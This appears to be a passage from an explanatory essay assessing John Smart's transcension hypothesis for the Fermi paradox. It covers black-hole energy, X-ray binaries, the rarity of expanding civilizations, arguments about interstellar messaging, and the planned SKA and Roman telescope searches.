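Energy is the advantage best supported by physics. Gas that spirals slowly towards a black hole heats up and radiates before it crosses the horizon. By the orbital formula that Pavlov uses, the gas has lost about 6% of its mass-energy by the time it reaches the innermost stable orbit of a non-spinning hole, or 32% if the hole's spin is 0.998. Fusion releases 0.7%, so the non-spinning hole yields about 8 times as much energy and the spinning one about 46 times as much. The second figure is close to the "about 50 times" that both Smart and Vidal quote. At 32%, one solar mass of gas could supply the Sun's present output for nearly five trillion years, compared with the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years.

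Smart derives a specific prediction from this. A mature civilization might turn a planet's mass into a black hole and feed it from its own star. Astronomers would see an X-ray binary, a pair in which a compact object pulls gas from a companion star, but the star would be about 1,000 times as massive as the black hole. Smart reported no such system among the roughly 100 X-ray binaries then known. Catalogues now list more than 500 in the Milky Way, and none is a confirmed example. All the compact objects with well-measured masses are about as massive as the Sun or more, though astronomers lack good measurements for many systems.

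The prediction is a good one because ordinary stars do not leave black holes as light as planets, though the Big Bang might have made some. A natural pair of this kind would also be unstable. When a heavy star loses gas to a much lighter companion, the orbit shrinks and the gas flows faster, so a pair that lasted for millions of years would suggest that something was regulating the flow. A Jupiter-mass black hole taking in gas as fast as radiation pressure normally allows would shine about 30 times as brightly as the Sun, largely in X-rays, and existing telescopes could detect it across much of the Galaxy. A black hole fed more slowly would be dimmer, so the failure to find one is mainly evidence against civilizations that feed theirs near this limit.

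But the hole would grow beyond its initial planet-sized mass. If it produced the Sun's present output at 32% efficiency, the other 68% of the gas would double its mass in under seven billion years, so the 1,000 to 1 ratio describes only an early stage. A civilization that glows in X-rays would also remain visible, which conflicts somewhat with the hypothesis's claim that civilizations vanish from view.

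Vidal expects such civilizations to be visible. He accepts the inward trend but expects energy use to keep growing alongside efficiency, so an advanced civilization could reach the end of Barrow's scale and also harness a whole star. He suggested that some of the 18 X-ray binaries then known to contain black holes might be civilizations of this kind, with the hole serving as a computer or some unknown technology that needs the star's energy. He proposed looking for signs of control in the flow of gas. He conceded that the binaries might all be natural, but compared them to waterfalls, which form naturally but can still be dammed.

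One of Vidal's tests for artificial black holes, a mass below three solar masses, now looks unreliable. He reasoned that natural collapse should leave a neutron star below that mass, but in 2017 gravitational-wave detectors recorded two neutron stars merging into an object of about 2.7 solar masses. Most astronomers think it became a black hole, so black holes that light can apparently form naturally. Vidal has also widened the search, proposing in 2016 that various binaries that feed on stars might be living "stellivores", and in 2024 that some pulsars with a companion that is losing mass could be steerable engines. Few astronomers have taken up the idea, because ordinary astrophysics explains these systems well enough.

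Nor does the energy argument favour staying at home, since a civilization could feed a hole from every star it settled.

### Waiting for the neighbours

If civilizations neither travel nor signal, they need some other way to learn from one another. Smart expects their black holes to bring them together as galaxies merge. The wait might seem short to them because time passes more slowly near a black hole.

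A nearby case is the Andromeda galaxy, which has about an even chance of merging with the Milky Way within the next ten billion years, according to simulations that Till Sawala and colleagues published in 2025. Astronomers had long expected a collision in four to five billion years. A merger of galaxies does not merge the small objects inside them, because a Jupiter-mass hole is less than six metres across and stars are typically several light-years apart. If Andromeda and the Milky Way merged, the supermassive holes at their centres would probably merge too, but the billions of small ones would pass by each other.

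Waiting longer makes the odds worse. The astrophysicists Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin calculated in 1997 that chance encounters will throw most stars out of their galaxies over about 10¹⁹ years, while a small minority fall into the central black hole. Light objects are the easiest to throw out, so a planet-mass hole that had consumed its star's gas would be unlikely to reach the centre. Accelerating expansion would then carry many of the ejected objects permanently out of each other's reach. Even if time ran a million times slower for a civilization, the wait would still last ten trillion years.

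A civilization could steer its black hole towards the others, but that is interstellar travel, and moving a planet's mass takes an enormous amount of energy. Hippke describes a much lighter option, which is to send the contents of brains as stored data. Molecular storage can hold about 10²³ bits per gram, so the contents of every human brain, roughly 10²⁵ bits, would fit into about 100 grams, not counting shielding and the ship itself. Small, slow probes could carry whole populations between the stars while remaining practically undetectable. Hippke calls this a possible and apparently unexplored form of transcension. As in Smart's version, the civilization miniaturizes and goes silent, but it also travels between stars.

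### Seeding new universes

Smart's most speculative suggestion is that civilizations enter black holes to help the universe reproduce. It builds on Smolin's idea of cosmological natural selection, or natural selection among universes. If it worked, it would also answer Hanson, who made an exception for civilizations that can create new universes. But no established theory describes a passage from a black hole into a new universe, let alone one that information or a civilization could get through.

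Smolin's theory makes a testable prediction. Universes that produce more black holes leave more descendants, so ours should produce close to the maximum possible number. A universe can produce more black holes if its neutron stars collapse at a lower mass. Smolin predicted that no neutron star would exceed 1.6 solar masses, and later raised the limit to about two. Astronomers have since measured the pulsar J0740+6620 at 2.08 solar masses, give or take 0.07, and J0952−0607 at about 2.35, give or take 0.17. The first measurement is just consistent with a limit of two, but the second makes that limit doubtful.

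Smart gives intelligence a role in the reproduction of universes that Smolin does not, so heavy neutron stars do not refute him directly. Vidal calls his own version of that idea "cosmological artificial selection". But astronomers estimate that dying stars have already left around 100 million black holes in the Milky Way. If each of them starts a universe, a civilization that makes one more adds almost nothing, and selection would favour physics that produces many heavy stars. Intelligence would matter only if civilizations made hundreds of millions of black holes in each galaxy, or passed on something through them that dead stars cannot. Smart hopes for the latter, but nobody has proposed a mechanism that physicists could test.

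## Why no civilization would spread or signal, and how to check

Even if black holes offered everything Smart hopes for, a single civilization that preferred ordinary space could still fill the Galaxy. Smart has to explain why there would be almost no exceptions, and why civilizations that stay at home would not at least send a message. He also lists things astronomers could look for to test his hypothesis.

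### Rare failures of development

In the abstract of *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart calls civilizations that resist transcension "developmental failures" and argues that such failures are "statistically very rare late in the life cycle" of anything that develops. He points out that embryos fail far more often than adults. On this view, many young civilizations may destroy themselves, but one that has built thinking machines is past the dangerous stage and will almost certainly transcend.

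Hart argued in his 1975 paper that a lack of interest in space travel might explain why one alien species stayed at home, but an explanation of the whole silence has to cover every species at every stage of its history. Ćirković calls this requirement non-exclusivity, following a 1983 review by the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, and defines it by how many separate causes an explanation needs. One civilization destroying itself in a nuclear war doesn't explain the silence, and if they all do, the same disaster has to happen independently many times. A gamma-ray burst that causes extinctions across much of the Galaxy is a better explanation because it is a single cause.

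Smart could say that his hypothesis also has a single cause, since the same physics drives every civilization inward. But a general tendency can have exceptions, which Brin compares to biker gangs that refuse to live like everyone else. Smart replies that development tolerates local deviation, just as a body still matures even though some of its cells develop abnormally all the time.

This reply shows only that most civilizations could transcend despite a few rebels. A rebel with self-replicating probes would not stay local. Even Vidal, Smart's longtime collaborator, accepts this point about expansion. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the argument for a visited galaxy "works with just one civilization".

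For Smart's hypothesis to hold, civilizations that expand must be extremely rare. His 2018 revision uses a range of 2 million to 2 billion civilizations in the Galaxy's history. The expected number that expand falls below one only if each civilization's chance of expanding is less than 1 in 2 million at the lower figure, or 1 in 2 billion at the upper. Even at exactly those rates, there is a 63% probability that at least one expands. For 95% confidence that none does, the chance must be about 20 times smaller. That chance must also account for every faction within a civilization that could launch a probe.

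| Kind of failure | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Expansion, if 2 million civilizations produce one expander | 1 in 2 million |
| Expansion, if 2 billion civilizations produce one expander | 1 in 2 billion |
| Major birth defects, per baby born in the US | 1 in 33 |
| Cancer, per person | 2 in 5 |
| Cancer, per cell | 1 in 75 trillion |

Whole organisms fail far too often for Smart's purposes, but cells are reliable enough. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that people have about 30 trillion cells and that about 40% of people develop cancer. If civilizations were as reliable as cells, even 2 billion of them would almost certainly produce no expander.

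Unlike civilizations, however, cells share a genome, constantly exchange signals with their neighbours, and live in a body whose immune system kills many abnormal cells. A galactic immune system would need someone in ordinary space to find and stop expanding civilizations, and whoever did so would also be an exception to transcension.

Cancer also becomes more common with age. Human cancers typically need six or seven rare mutations, and in the standard model the chance of getting n mutations grows as the nth power of time. With six mutations, doubling the time multiplies the risk by 64. Smart's best defence is that a civilization that transcends within a few centuries has little time to go wrong.

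In his exchange with the reader who suspected survivorship bias, Smart called the growing reliability of organisms a "survivor curve" and added that the regulation behind it eventually makes old organisms brittle. But a survivor curve records deaths, and an embryo that fails usually dies and disappears from view. A civilization that "fails" by spreading across the Galaxy is thriving and becomes easier to see, so Smart's analogy gives no reason to expect such failures to disappear.

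### Loud civilizations from other galaxies

An expanding civilization could also come from outside the Milky Way. Hanson and colleagues divide civilizations into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. A civilization that transcends is quiet. In their model, quiet civilizations occasionally give rise to loud ones. The researchers estimate how common loud civilizations are from when humanity appeared and the absence of visible alien territory.

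On their middle estimate, quiet civilizations must outnumber loud ones by more than 10,000 to one before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our Galaxy. The required ratio rises in proportion to the number of quiet civilizations, so Smart's 2 million would need a ratio of about 20 billion to one, and his 2 billion would need 20 trillion to one. These ratios are 10,000 times higher than if we considered the Milky Way alone, because loud civilizations from other galaxies could have reached us too.

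The four researchers call these odds of becoming loud "depressingly low", since they suspect that many civilizations are quiet because they have died out or become permanently limited. Smart would count most of the quiet ones as successes. He could also reject the model's premise that humanity has a real chance of becoming loud. If that chance is exactly zero for every civilization, no loud ones exist and the ratio has no limit.

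But Smart would then lose the model's explanation for why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise much later, on planets around stars that outlive the Sun. Hanson and colleagues argue that loud civilizations will fill the universe before then, so any civilization that finds it empty must be early. Without loud civilizations, Smart needs another explanation, such as that planets around long-lived stars are rarely habitable.

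### The case against sending messages

A civilization could turn inward and still leave a radio transmitter running. Smart's first argument against sending messages to other civilizations (METI) is that there is too little time for a conversation. If the nearest neighbour is 100 light-years away, each exchange takes 200 years, so a civilization with 600 years left before transcension has time for only three.

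Smart's second argument is that advice sent in one-way messages from an older civilization would turn the receivers into copies of the sender. Civilizations would then have less to teach one another if they later merge. He expects mature civilizations to recognize this harm and adopt an ethical ban on one-way messages and probes. This makes transcension a variant of the astronomer John Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations deliberately leave younger ones alone.

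In the 2012 abstract, Smart is undecided about one-way messages or probes sent before transcension. He calls them "the only real communication option", but then suggests that a ban on them "might emerge". In the 2018 revision, he gives more weight to the case against them.

By Smart's numbers, conversation would be even harder than he says. If 2 billion civilizations arose evenly over 2 billion years, and each had a window of 600 years, only about 600 would be in that window at once. Spread across the Galaxy's disc, they would typically be some 1,800 light-years from their nearest neighbour, so even a single exchange would take longer than the window. But the same distances weaken the case for a ban on sending messages. A message would usually arrive before a civilization had arisen or after it had transcended, so few civilizations could become copies of the sender.

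Nor would every message reduce variety. A sender could list what it had already tried, so that others could try something else.

If transcension is inevitable, it is hard to see why civilizations would need a ban on sending messages. No message could prevent transcension, and a civilization absorbed in its own inner space might not bother to send one. If some civilizations would send messages without a ban, all of them would have to obey the ban for it to work. Ćirković objects to the zoo hypothesis because it too assumes cultural uniformity across the Galaxy.

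Humans have already broken the supposed rule. Starting in 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a large radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars. According to Smart, he did this without asking permission or consulting many others. Smart allows for "brief broadcasts" from immature civilizations like ours. But such a civilization could also build an automatic beacon that kept transmitting after its makers transcended. Hanson and colleagues point out that these beacons might be much easier to find than living civilizations.

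Smart's argument gives humans only a weak reason not to send messages. Kent (2011) offers a more practical reason in *Too Damned Quiet?*. He suggests that some selection process may wipe out species that advertise themselves, so intelligent species might choose to be discreet. This danger doesn't depend on black holes, but if it comes from other civilizations, some of them must still be active in ordinary space. Smart favours Brin's position that an international debate should come before any more messages.

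### Signals that stop

Smart expects civilizations to be detectable for about 200 years, while their radio, television and radar signals leak into space. He expects the leakage to end as machine intelligence takes over. He estimates that between 20 and 20,000 civilizations in the Galaxy are leaking signals now.

The number of signals at any moment is the number of civilizations multiplied by how long each one leaks, divided by the period over which they arose. If 2 million civilizations leak for 200 years each and produce 20 signals at any moment, they must all have arisen within about 20 million years. The upper figures imply the same period. This is far too short, given the typical head start of 1.9 billion years Ćirković cites. Spreading the same civilizations over 2 billion years reduces the estimate to between 0.2 and 200 signals.

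At the low end, the Galaxy usually contains no leakage, so we would learn little from a failed search. At the high end, the nearest source would typically be about 3,000 light-years away. Sofia Sheikh and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a civilization with our current instruments could detect Earth's mobile-phone signals from only about 4 light-years away. A powerful planetary radar beam could be detectable from 12,000 light-years away, but only by someone in its path.

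The best evidence for transcension would be several detected signals that later stopped. With 2 billion civilizations over 2 billion years, about one signal in the Galaxy would end each year. With 2 million, about one would end every thousand years. Even if astronomers saw signals stop, they could not conclude that the senders had transcended, because a civilization would also fall silent if it destroyed itself or moved its communications to cable and optical fibre.

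### Planets that vanish

Smart's other prediction is more distinctive, because using cable would not make a planet disappear. If a civilization compressed its planet into a black hole, astronomers could still measure the wobble that the planet's gravity causes in its star, but the planet would no longer dim the star when it passed in front. Jupiter blocks about 1% of the Sun's light for an observer in line with its orbit. A black hole of the same mass would block essentially none, and its gravity would focus the sunlight, making the Sun look about 18 parts per million brighter.

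Most planets never pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth. For a twin of Earth and the Sun, the chance of this alignment is only about 1 in 200. A wobble without dimming is therefore evidence of transcension only if astronomers also know that the orbit is edge-on. It would be better evidence if the dimming stopped while the wobble continued, but orbits can also tilt naturally, as happens with the planet Kepler-413b, which drifts in and out of alignment. A convincing case would need precise measurements of the orbit's tilt, but it would be a much stronger sign of transcension than radio silence.

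Smart also predicts that an inner ring of the Galaxy's habitable region, which he calls the galactic transcension zone, will contain far fewer planets with signs of life than the region farther out. Stars nearer the centre tend to be older, so civilizations there should have had more time to transcend.

The predicted shortage of living planets depends on how many of them produce civilizations. Smart's upper figure of 2 billion civilizations is one for every 50 of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars. If a tenth of all stars had a living planet, at most a fifth of those planets could have vanished on average, though the share might be higher in the inner ring. At his lower figure, the share would be 1 in 5,000, too small for any survey to detect. The inner Galaxy might also have less life for ordinary reasons, since stars are more crowded there and more of them explode nearby. But explosions would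 leave dead planets in place, so astronomers could distinguish the two explanations if they could show that the planets themselves were missing.

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), expect advanced civilizations to move the other way, towards the cold outer Galaxy. Their reason is the minimum energy cost of processing a bit:

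maximum bits processed = E / (kT ln 2),

where E is the energy available, T is the temperature of the computer's surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature doubles the computing from the same energy. Starlight warms the inner Galaxy more, so they predict that civilizations will migrate outward until matter becomes too scarce.

The gain from leaving our part of the Galaxy seems small, though. From the energy densities that Ćirković and Bradbury give, a large black object far from any star in the Sun's neighbourhood would settle at about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. The background radiation sets a floor of 2.7 degrees, so moving farther out could improve efficiency by less than 30%. A civilization would gain much more by moving away from its own star. A black hole could in principle be an even colder place to dump heat, since one of Jupiter's mass is colder than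 a ten-thousandth of a degree. That favours Smart's destination but doesn't support his inner ring, which depends on the age of the stars.

### Where the searches stand

None of these predictions had been decisively tested by late 2026. The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in South Africa and Australia, should eventually improve the search for leakage. SKAO, the organization building it, plans 197 dishes and 512 stations of smaller antennas, but is first building 144 dishes and 307 stations. Twum (2026), in *SKA Status Update*, reported in June that the Australian telescope had produced its first image and the South African one had passed two of the technical tests it needed to do the same. Smith (2026), in *The SKA Observatory*, told astronomers that real data "will soon be available". Those first observations are meant to check the telescopes, and a search long enough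 to see signals stop is much further off.

The most important new instrument for finding planets towards the galactic centre is the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which launched in August 2026. NASA (2026) announced on September 15 that the telescope's team had activated its main camera. Kovac reports in *NASA's Roman Space Telescope could find alien Earths* that Roman will spend more than a quarter of its five-year primary mission on a patch of sky about the size of eight full moons, taking an image every 12 minutes. Astronomers expect it to find around 100,000 planets that dim their stars by passing in front of them.

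Roman will also detect planets by microlensing, in which the gravity of a star and its planets briefly makes a more distant star look brighter. The effect depends on mass, so a planet that had become a black hole would look like any other planet. Astronomers could in principle compare a microlensing count with a count of planets that dim their stars, and a surplus of unseen masses would be interesting. But the two counts mostly cover different planets, because microlensing is best at finding planets on wide orbits and dimming is best at finding those close in.

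The survey will not show which of these planets have life. Microlensing events happen once, and few of the planets found that way can ever be observed again. Detecting life is hard even on much closer planets. Some scientists have claimed a gas in the atmosphere of K2-18b, about 124 light-years away, as a sign of life, but in their review Vidal and colleagues call the presence of life there highly speculative.

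That review, from May 2026, includes the inward view in the search by presenting Barrow's scale alongside Kardashev's and having a section on compact objects. It deliberately leaves out the Fermi paradox, so it does not assess transcension as an answer to it. It recommends looking for anomalies of any kind and designing searches that produce useful science even if they find no aliens. Roman's planet survey meets the second aim, whether or not Smart's missing planets exist.
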